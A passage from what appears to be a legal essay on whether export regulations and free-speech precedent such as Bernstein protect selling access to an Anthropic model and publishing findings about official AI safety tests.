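None of these arguments about publication fits the Anthropic directive well, because the company was selling access and had not published its weights. The export regulations may offer a better defence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model may not be a controlled release even if, as the government might argue, users can copy its abilities by training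 another model on its answers. A company that sued on 23 June also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

The rulings are most useful to researchers who write about AI tests. Bernstein wanted to publish a paper and readable source code, and Rozenshtein agrees that his own argument about weights does not extend to such material. An independent researcher who found that an official test missed a serious danger would therefore have a strong claim to publish the method, at least if it included no classified information. People who saw the government's threshold in confidence would have much less freedom to say what was wrong with it.
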